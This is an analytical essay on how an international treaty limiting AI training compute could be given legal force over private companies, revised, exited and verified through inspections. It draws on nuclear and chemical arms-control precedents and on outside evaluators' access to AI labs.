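As a last resort, the operator must switch the chips off if inspectors cannot be confident about what they are doing, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten take this rule from the draft by Scher and colleagues. A shutdown is much easier to verify than any kind of use, because a meter can easily show that 10 megawatts of chips have stopped drawing power, even though it cannot show what a busy chip is calculating. Inspectors can also cut the supply to a whole site from one point. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider known sites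 a solvable problem and expect an agreement to fail first because of hidden ones.

That seems right as a matter of engineering, but it shows how expensive poor verification would be. At $30,000 a chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would have $3 billion of equipment idle, including chips that had only served customers or run scientific simulations. Better checks would let inspectors leave more of those chips running.

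## What legal mandate would reach private companies?

Inspectors need a legal right to attach sensors to a company's power cables or re-run its training, and companies own most of the machines. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and companies such as Amazon, Google and OpenAI cannot join one. A treaty that limits compute does not usually make it illegal for a company to exceed the limit. Each government first has to pass a law that applies the limit to companies.

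Asking companies to bind themselves would be quicker, but Chesterman (2021) argues in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that AI is too scattered and competitive for such promises to be easy to monitor, and that strict limits need states behind them. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit has the same weakness because it relies on developers' promises. Chesterman considers the best-known success of self-regulation, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where more than a hundred biologists agreed on safety rules for gene-splicing and put off the most dangerous experiments. Almost all of them worked for public institutions and trusted each other to keep to the rules, which many countries soon turned into laws or conditions of funding. AI researchers met at the same place in 2017, but the principles they wrote carry little authority.

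### From treaty to company

Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of MIRI's limit. The usual legal chain would have four links:

1. The United States promises other states that nobody under its jurisdiction will exceed the limit, and that it will report runs of this size.
2. Congress passes a law that makes larger runs an offence and puts an agency in charge of licences.
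3. The company sends that agency its code and an estimate of the compute, and the agency reports the planned run to the monitoring body.
4. If the company lies, American prosecutors can charge it. The monitoring body can complain only to the American government.

The NPT reaches private companies mainly through their governments. States without nuclear weapons promise to accept IAEA safeguards, and each then negotiates a separate agreement with the agency. The standard agreement requires the state to keep national accounts of its nuclear material. A power company reports to its own government under national law, and the government reports to the IAEA. New members have 18 months to bring an agreement into force, but North Korea joined in 1985 and went more than six years without one, so the inspections required by the treaty did not begin there until 1992.

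The NPT is a poor guide to handling the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Both are among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty does not require to accept safeguards, although all five have volunteered some civilian sites.

Nuclear inspection is a better precedent for Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which would let inspectors into TSMC's factories without anyone having to settle whether Taiwan is a state.

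The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closer precedent for companies because it covers a large private industry and exempts no member. Every member must ban forbidden work on its territory, back the ban with criminal penalties and set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. Companies therefore learn their duties from national law. The convention also groups chemicals by danger and sets thresholds for each group. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. Members must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and the OPCW can routinely inspect plants that make more than 200 tonnes.

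However, national law can come late and be narrower than the treaty. The convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the American law until October 1998, and inspections of commercial plants in the United States began only in May 2000. The law also allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the convention does not contain. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover a woman who had put toxic chemicals on a rival's door handle, because Congress had not clearly meant it to reach ordinary local crimes. A court could read an AI law just as narrowly, perhaps by deciding that "training" did not include a second company's changes to a finished model.

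A three-year delay would matter much more for AI than it did for phosgene. An AI treaty could reduce the risk by including a model law and taking effect for each state only once that state had passed that law.

MIRI's drafts are less specific about national law than the chemical convention. Under the ISIA draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, each state must not "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits. The draft requires a domestic agency with penalties for banned research, but does not specify how states should punish a banned training run or whether they should issue licences. A state that discovers an illegal run must halt and report it, so an honest government can still comply when one of its companies has broken the rules.

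The two drafts also differ on permission. Under the ISIA draft, the company could start its run if the agency did not reply in time. The version by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop a fairly small training run in Texas, and an American inspector could stop one in Brazil. This gives the United States and China strong assurance about each other, but a company would have no obvious remedy if an inspector refused for commercial or political reasons.

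Licensing could also work through chip owners. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal under which firms would need a licence to train models with more than a set amount of compute, and cloud providers would turn away customers without one. Another proposal would have providers check their customers' identities, as banks do, and report any that match a high-risk profile. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a law that covered a few cloud companies would reach them too.

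Projects that cross borders need clearer rules about which government is responsible. If an American developer rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean firm, Malaysia has authority over the data center, Singapore over the chips' owner and the United States over the developer. The ISIA draft does not define "jurisdiction", so each government could leave enforcement to the other two. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to extend their criminal law to their citizens abroad, and an AI treaty could require the same for companies. Malaysia would then be responsible for the chips and the United States for the training run.

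In a few areas, international bodies deal with companies directly. The EU can fine AI developers itself because its members gave it that power within their own market. A company that wants to explore the deep seabed for minerals needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a member state to sponsor it. An AI agency could similarly require anyone buying a large number of chips to sign a contract that includes inspection rights. It would still need a treaty among the chip-making states, because otherwise a company could refuse to sign and buy the chips anyway.

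### Five routes to a mandate

States could create the duty to pass these laws in several ways:

| Route | Whom it binds | How fast it could act | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty open to all | States that ratify it | Years; the chemical convention took four from signature to taking effect | Any state whose ratification the treaty makes essential |
| Framework convention with later protocols | Members, but the limits bind only those that also join the protocol | From convention to binding limits, about four years for ozone and thirteen for climate | Nobody can stop the others, but any state can stay out |
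| Security Council resolution under Chapter VII | All UN members | Weeks or months | Any of the five permanent members |
| Agreement among a few states | The states that sign | Months if their leaders are determined, otherwise years | Each of the states it depends on |
| New tasks for an existing organisation | Nobody new, unless members accept new duties | Months for voluntary work, years for a change of statute | Usually a large minority of members |

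A treaty open to all states would have the broadest consent, but its own rules can delay it from taking effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has been open for signature since 1996 and will not take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, which several, including the United States and China, have not done. States negotiating an AI treaty would similarly have to choose between waiting for every important state and starting without some. In the United States, a formal treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress would probably have to pass a separate law before the limits applied to companies.

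A framework convention states general aims and leaves firm limits to later agreements called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report that two legal researchers, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, recommend that an AI convention list its planned protocols at the start, with a timetable, and set out how to verify them. That would help, but it would not force anyone to join. In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each party decides for itself whether any use of AI needs a ban. China took no part in drafting it.

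The Security Council can act much faster. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare a threat to peace and impose duties on every member state. It needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. It ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime 17 days after the September 2001 attacks on the United States. Resolution 1540, from 2004, is closer to what an AI limit would need, because it requires all states to pass laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But it created no inspectorate, and many states took years to pass the laws. Some governments also object to fifteen states making law for everyone.

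An agreement between the United States and China would need the fewest signatures. PauseAI also puts those two first, followed by the EU. But talks between two governments can still be slow. The American and Soviet governments negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991. A US-China agreement also would not bind a company in the Gulf or in India unless that company's government joined.

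The United States and China could first agree on a limit, then seek a UN Security Council resolution requiring all states to pass matching laws. Only Russia, Britain and France could still veto it at that point. This seems the most plausible way to reach companies everywhere within a year or two, but the United States and China have not made such an agreement.

Giving the work to an existing organisation would save time on hiring and administration, but it wouldn't create any duty to obey. For example, the duty to admit IAEA inspectors came mainly from the NPT. Changing the agency's statute is slow because two-thirds of its members must accept an amendment. Members approved an amendment to enlarge the board in 1999, but too few have ratified it since. The national AI safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues would use already have technical staff, but they too would need a treaty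 to create that duty.

States could also try to reach companies through trade, without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan for an International AI Organisation that would certify states whose rules met its standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A company would want its government to qualify so that it could keep its foreign customers. This pressure could work well on small countries that export AI services, but probably less well on the United States or China, whose home markets are large enough to support their own developers.

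### Do states already have a duty to act?

A monitoring body could build on existing international law if that law already requires states to control dangerous AI, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They begin with the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to the environment. It holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. States have since applied the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues think it now covers any grave but uncertain risk, including human extinction caused by AI.

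They also connect this principle to the right to life. Human rights law places no direct duties on companies, as they acknowledge, but it requires states to protect people from dangerous private activities. In cases about a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes, the European Court of Human Rights held that this duty could apply before anyone had been harmed. For dangerous activities, its case law requires rules on licensing, operation and supervision that bind everyone involved. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. The duty can also cover harm abroad that begins on a state's own territory, as harm from a dangerous AI probably would.

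The argument has two weak points. First, courts have not settled whether the precautionary principle is general law. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had ruled authoritatively on this. Some lawyers think the principle applies only to the environment, and others think it permits regulation but does not require it. Second, the cases on the right to life mostly concern known dangers, such as landfill gas, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

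Critics quoted by Druzin and colleagues say regulators should wait, because AI's benefits are concrete and this danger is speculative. But even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts the principle for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good argument for some regulation, but it does not show that a state breaks the law by choosing mild regulation.

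Even if the whole argument is right, it would authorise very little international inspection, because the duty falls on each state, which can choose how to meet it. A government that licensed its AI companies and sent its own inspectors could say it had done enough, whether its limit was 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²⁶. The most useful precedent for a monitoring body is a 2001 order from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in a dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant. The tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Britain and Ireland to cooperate in exchanging information about the plant's risks. A state might therefore have to answer a neighbour's questions about a giant training run, but that is a much weaker duty than admitting foreign inspectors.

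The duty would also be hard to apply in China and the United States, where it matters most. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the UN committee that monitors it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but a customary right to life does not give anyone a right to inspect.

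The principle would be more useful as a defence. Trade bodies have accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it protects health. A state that blocked chip sales or refused an unlicensed model could use the same reasoning if another state challenged it.

### Who would change the limits

A fixed compute limit becomes outdated, so a mandate has to specify who may revise it. National laws usually leave this to officials. Biden's executive order, for example, assigned it to the Secretary of Commerce. Proposals for international limits call for reviews at intervals ranging from every couple of months to every year.

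The ISIA draft allows much faster changes. If inaction would pose a security risk, the agency's director-general can immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that owners must register and the boundaries of banned research. The change lasts 30 days and then lapses unless the 15-seat executive council approves it. The council has 24 hours to seek consensus. If it fails, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could confirm a new limit for every company in every member state.

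Most algorithmic progress is too slow to justify this emergency power. At the pace Scher and colleagues assume, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 9% in 30 days, which a regular review could easily handle. The power would be useful after a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 when it appeared. To offset a similar advance, the director-general would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²³.

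The council appoints the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss them by a two-thirds vote. But under the draft, the director-general could still make the same emergency change again on day 31, after the first one lapses. Requiring the council's consent to repeat a lapsed change would close that gap with little loss of speed. The draft also gives companies no right of appeal, so if the agency keeps extending its review of a training run, only the company's government can object.

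A new limit also has to be put into national law, which may take more than 30 days. In 2006 an American appeals court ruled that decisions about the pesticide methyl bromide, made by members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, after the United States had joined, were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress would therefore need to authorise an agency in advance to adopt emergency limits by regulation. Otherwise an emergency limit could expire before it applied to any American company.

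Under the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the members can tighten controls on chemicals that the treaty already covers, as long as they include majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds all members six months later. This is a sensible model for routine changes to a compute limit, because it gives companies time to adapt and stops a small group from deciding alone. The emergency power could then be limited to sudden advances.

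In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council's two founding members, the United States and China, may invite other states to join its discussions without a vote. Either founding member could let an emergency limit lapse by refusing to approve it, so approval could quickly become leverage in another dispute. The council can amend the agreement by consensus, while the agreement's other members can only make recommendations.

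The ISIA draft requires every member to accept an amendment, although silence for 90 days counts as acceptance if the council recommends it. This would give India or France a real say, whereas in the two-power version they would have to accept whatever Washington and Beijing agreed or leave. The smaller council is simpler to set up, but a government with no vote on its rules has little reason to impose costly ones on its own companies.

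### How long it would last and how states could leave

Both MIRI drafts would last indefinitely. A state could withdraw after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, wording that many arms treaties use. During those 12 months it would have to hand over its registered AI chips and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this goes further than the exit terms they could readily find in earlier treaties. The United States would lose most of the hardware behind its AI industry if it left. The rule makes a planned exit very unattractive, but it also gives a government determined to leave a strong reason to break it.

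Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's registered clusters. Chips could instead require regular approval from several states to keep running, or states could keep key data centres in third countries.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) assumes that states have no such controls and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. It considers an agreement to limit compute between China and the members of NATO, and recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the limit. The conditions for raising it would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could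 extend the agreement for two years or end it.

None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey specify conditions that would end the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the final year preparing to race as soon as the limit expired. Safety conditions would be more accurate but harder to agree on. If the limit ended after a long period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident, and a good record with restricted models would not prove that larger ones were safe.

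Finke would let a state leave after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up with the members. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to equip a frontier data centre, so a member could leave before the outsider got ahead. That is fairly short for a treaty, in the lowest third of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. The NPT requires three months' notice, and a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons requires twelve.

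The ISIA draft's longer withdrawal notice is meant to protect the remaining states from the one that leaves. Finke's shorter period mainly protects the leaving state, which keeps its chips and could finish a banned training run within days of its notice expiring. A short notice period might persuade more governments to join, but it would give the remaining members little time to respond if one left.

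Members might still be able to leave a treaty that had no exit clause. Under the general law of treaties, they could normally do so only if all the other parties agreed or the treaty implied a right to withdraw. A state can also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed, and Finke thinks an outsider's rapid advances might count as such a change. Even when a treaty has an exit clause, other states may dispute a withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and many members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

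A treaty can also lose its force without any member leaving. Finke notes that raising a compute limit far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement. Under the ISIA draft, changing the treaty's purpose requires unanimity, but a council majority can change the limit, and the draft sets no threshold at which an increase would count as a change of purpose. Capping how far the council could raise the limit in one year would make it harder to abandon the treaty this way.

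National laws that applied a treaty's limits to companies would usually remain in force after the treaty ended, until each parliament repealed them. A government that left the treaty to race ahead in AI would probably repeal its law at once, but companies in more cautious countries could remain under the old limit for years.

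## What could inspectors demand to see, and how would secrets be protected?

A right of entry is of little use unless the treaty also specifies what inspectors may examine. The records that would show whether a training run is legal would also be valuable to a rival company or a foreign army, so even law-abiding owners have a reason to hide them.

Inspectors can learn how large a project is without seeing many secrets. Counting chips reveals little beyond what outsiders can already estimate from sales records and satellite images. To learn what the chips are for, inspectors have to look at the training code, the data or the model, which developers guard most closely.

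### From paperwork to permanent presence

Inspectors could work from documents, talk to staff, visit on a schedule, live beside the site or arrive at short notice:

| Access | What it shows about size | What it shows about purpose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and records | Chip purchases, power bills, declared FLOP | Training plans, code and logs | Anything the owner leaves out or forges |
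| Interviews with staff | Clusters that staff know about | What each team is working on | Secrets that only a few people know |
| Routine visits | Chips on the floor, checked against the register | A little, from records examined on site | Undeclared sites, and changes between visits |
| Permanent presence | Every delivery and removal of chips | A good deal, if inspectors can also see the work | Undeclared sites |
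| Short-notice visits to suspected sites | Whether unregistered chips are there | Whatever the operator has not erased | Sites that nobody suspects |

The ISIA draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would use all five. Before a declared training run, the state would have to give the agency's staff supervised access to all the training data, with a log of who opened what and safeguards against copying. The agency could forbid the run if this access was too limited. Registered sites would be under continuous monitoring, which could include resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. The agency could also place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research.

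Routine visits have the longest record. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 OPCW inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then inspectors had visited about 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These visits are cooperative, and inspectors mainly check that a declaration is correct. The AI equivalent would be to check a sample of the serial numbers in the racks against the register, which a small team could do.

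Permanent presence is rarer, but rivals have accepted it. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams monitored the gates and did not need to see how the factories worked, because a banned missile was too big to leave unnoticed.

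The same arrangement would suit a chip factory, or a data centre from which nobody may remove chips. It would be much worse at stopping anyone from removing a model, because a model with 700 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

### What existing inspectorates suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026, after a two-day research event at Uppsala University. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and compared treaties whose members inspect each other with those that use an international organisation.

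Treaties with many members used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Two-state treaties did so 4.9% of the time, and otherwise the parties did the inspecting themselves. The organisations relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses that protect spy satellites and similar tools from interference were in two-state treaties, so the ISIA draft, which has such a clause, would be unusual for a treaty open to everyone.

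Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as the main method and visits as a backup. This is sensible, but the data support it only weakly. The counts are small (4.9% is probably two mechanisms out of 41), and the data cover what negotiators chose, not whether it worked. An agreement that only the United States and China controlled, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would fit the two-state pattern better.

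In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to judge whether a country's nuclear programme is peaceful, and looked for an AI counterpart to each. Krawec assessed how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want to use it and how soon it could start.

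Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

- **A database of public information, rated high.** The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. Researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reports, rated medium.** Some states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore. AI companies could similarly publish summaries of their computing use, but only if they were willing.
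- **A full inventory of each site, rated low.** Nuclear plants must list all their material by type, amount and place. A data centre could list its chips, memory and network equipment in confidence, but nobody yet has the power to demand such a list.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easily someone could start each option. The order would be nearly reversed if the options were ranked by how much they would help show whether a project is over a limit, with the inventory first and public information last. Epoch AI's data already provide some of what the database would.

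The IAEA gets much of its confidence from comparing a state's reports with what IAEA inspectors collect and what the agency learns elsewhere. Krawec recommends checking overlapping sources against each other in the same way for AI.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

Routine visits go only to sites that a state has declared. For other sites, the ISIA draft relies on challenge inspections. Suppose China suspects that a warehouse in Texas holds 10,000 unregistered H100s:

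1. **Request.** China gives its evidence to the agency and asks for an inspection. The agency's own analysts could also bring a case to the Executive Council without waiting for a state to complain.
2. **Vote.** The council can ask for more information, drop the matter or approve the inspection. Approval takes a majority, or eight of the 15 members. The United States has one vote and no veto.
3. **Notice.** Once the agency calls the inspection, the United States has 24 hours to open the warehouse. In the meantime, officials from the agency or a member state may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave it.
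4. **Entry.** The team consists of agency officials whom both China and the United States have approved. The agency keeps lists of approved inspectors so that this need not take long.
5. **Report.** The inspectors tell the council only what bears on the treaty, and must protect everything else they have seen.

The agency could do this at most 20 times a year in any one country, although a majority of the council could change that limit.

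Inspectors who give a day's notice could still find the hardware. In standard eight-chip servers, 10,000 H100s weigh about 160 tonnes, which is too much to move out unnoticed while people are watching the gate. Having the chips at an undeclared site would itself be a violation. But the operator could erase the disks in minutes, so the inspectors might never learn what the chips had been used to train.

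The draft also sets no deadline for the council's vote, so a suspect could have weeks of warning while diplomats argued. It does not specify which rooms or records the team may open. And if the agency's analysts bring the case, there is no accusing state to approve the inspectors.

### The chemical weapons procedure

The Chemical Weapons Convention answers several of these questions, in some cases better:

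| | Chemical Weapons Convention | ISIA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start an inspection | Any member state | Any member state, or the council after the agency's own analysis |
| Council vote | Inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members object within 12 hours | Inspection needs 8 of 15 votes |
| Longest time from notice to entry | About five days | 24 hours |
| Objections to inspectors | Only before notice of an inspection | Both sides must approve the team |
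| Yearly limit for each country | None | 20 |

The chemical voting rule is much harder on a suspect, who would have to persuade three-quarters of the council to stop the visit. The ISIA draft is stricter about time. Chemical inspectors can reach the country 12 hours after giving notice, but the host may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. The warehouse's chips need only about three days to exceed the draft's training limit, so a run that started when the notice arrived could finish two days before chemical inspectors got in. Under the ISIA draft, the run would be about a third complete when inspectors entered.

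In more than 29 years, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lack of practice does not explain this, since the OPCW completed a trial inspection in the United States in 2001.

The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not ask for a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed three sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets.

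A government has several reasons not to request an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspected state used the five days to clean up, that state will claim to be innocent. It may also demand an inspection in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to use the procedure when the violator has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia. In Syria the OPCW also had another way to investigate, a fact-finding mission it set up in 2014.

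Under one proposal, the treaty would define in advance certain anomalies in data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services. Any of these would automatically trigger an inspection, without any state having to accuse another. For example, a site might report its chips as switched off but draw several megawatts for three days.

This addresses the right problem, because the chemical procedure failed at the request stage, before any vote. The difficulty would be false alarms, which could quickly use up 20 inspections a year. A trigger would have to rely on coarser signals than those from a monitor on each chip. It would probably work better if it first led to a demand for an explanation, and to a visit only if the answer was poor.

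A simpler approach is to let each side make a set number of inspections without giving a reason. New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each country 18 a year, and together they carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. Neither country had to accuse the other of anything, so the inspections were not insulting. An AI treaty could set aside half of the 20 for such visits, which would also make the other ten less dramatic.

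### What inspectors must not learn

Four kinds of secret would be at risk in an AI inspection, and a leak of each would do a different sort of harm.

- **Model weights,** another name for a model's parameters. Whoever copies them has the whole model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards.
- **Code and training methods.** An inspector could carry the main idea out in their head. A leaked method could also weaken the treaty itself, because other developers could then reach the same ability with less compute.
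- **User data.** To check a claim that chips were serving customers, inspectors might have to re-run real conversations, including medical and legal ones.
- **Military work.** The questions an army puts to a model could reveal its plans, even if the model is an ordinary one.

Chemical inspectors handle such conflicts through managed access, which lets the host hide things unrelated to the treaty. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It may limit the analysis of a sample to whether a listed chemical is present. It can also ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

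To count chips, inspectors could read serial numbers from randomly chosen racks while the host kept every screen off. That would not work if they needed to find out what the chips were computing. To examine code and data, inspectors could work in a guarded room on a computer with no network connection and take away only an agreed report. The technical checks on chips and power would help protect secrets as well as improve accuracy, because each check that worked would reduce how much inspectors had to read.

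People who see secrets must be required to keep them. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The ISIA draft forbids the agency to share information about a declared training run unless it finds a violation. If it does, it must give every member enough information to judge the finding. Details of an accused company's most advanced model could therefore go to dozens of governments, including some that back its rivals. It would be safer to show the full evidence to a small panel and give the other members the panel's conclusions.

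States have usually decided for themselves what inspectors may see at military sites. The United States' additional protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, gives inspectors wider access but excludes any activity "with direct national security significance", along with the places and information connected to it. The American government decides what qualifies. This exclusion does little damage to the NPT, which already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. It would seriously weaken an AI treaty, because a government could classify its largest training run and keep inspectors out.

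The ISIA draft has no such exclusion. Its agency would adapt its methods to how sensitive a site is and how likely it is to be doing AI work. At a military data centre, inspectors could rely on meters and sealed network links, without access to the computations. They would then be able to estimate the site's size fairly well but would have difficulty determining its purpose.

### Searches of private companies in the United States

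The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution protects the Texas warehouse's owner from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho against the owner's wishes. But they did not have to suspect the business of breaking the rules. A judge could issue the warrant if the inspectors had chosen the business under a neutral plan for selecting workplaces to inspect.

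Congress used this distinction in the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which a judge should grant if the government shows that the convention covers the plant. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, with probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime.

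Routine visits to registered data centres would fit this model easily. Short-notice visits would be harder, because the evidence might come from Chinese intelligence, and China would have to let an American judge see enough of it to establish probable cause. Judges can issue warrants within hours, so the 24-hour deadline might be met. But if the judge refused, the constitution would bar the visit and the United States would be in breach of the treaty. An automatic trigger could help here too, because a government can present a measured anomaly as evidence in court.

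The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in industries with a long history of close regulation. In 2015 it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car scrapyard. It refused to add hotels, so Congress could not assume that the exception would cover data centres. Congress could instead require companies to consent to inspection in order to get a licence to train large models, although they would probably challenge that in court.

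If exceeding the training limit were a crime, the Fifth Amendment would allow engineers to refuse to answer questions about it in interviews with inspectors. Prosecutors could partly solve this by promising not to use the engineers' answers against them.

The chemical law also lets a company claim compensation from the American government for losses caused by an inspection, including losses from disclosed trade secrets. This provision is worth copying because, although compensation would not recover a stolen model, it would give the government a financial reason to supervise the inspectors carefully.

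### Who would do the inspecting

Inspectors who examine code have to understand it about as well as the people who wrote it, who earn far more than international inspectors do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives than AI experts do. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. An AI inspector's knowledge could be out of date well before seven years have passed, but an inspector who leaves takes recent secrets to the next employer.

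Two hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, only about 7% of the price of the chips in one site with 100,000 H100s. But international organisations pay staff on a common scale, and members may not want to pay an inspector several times the director-general's salary. Many of the jobs don't need a leading engineer, because technicians can count chips, check seals and read meters. The body might therefore need only a few dozen specialists in how AI models are trained.

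Recruiting inspectors from industry would create conflicts of interest. The people best able to judge a company's code have often worked for it or for a competitor, and may own shares in either. It would help to bar inspectors from inspecting a former employer and to require a waiting period before they join a company they have inspected. Both rules would make the job less attractive, so inspectors would have to be paid more. Each country's right to approve inspectors would also shrink the pool, since the United States and China would probably reject many of each other's experts.

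### What companies already let outsiders see

Some AI companies already admit outside evaluators, on terms each company accepts. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* found no sign of special access for some time after that. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reported that evaluators often received limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

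That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted the evaluators to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained as well as the finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

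By mid-October, six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

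These terms took some negotiating. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Proposed safeguards included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from serving two laboratories at once.

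Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues working on other Anthropic projects cannot see the six evaluators' work. A treaty inspectorate could use the same rule to keep what it learned at one company from the staff who visited another.

These evaluators can follow a model through training and question the people who make the decisions, which is more access than a treaty inspector could expect. They could probably establish a run's size and purpose more reliably than an inspector using cameras and power meters. But their job is to assess risk, and Anthropic considers its computing and training details too sensitive to publish, so METR might know that a run had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and be unable to disclose it.

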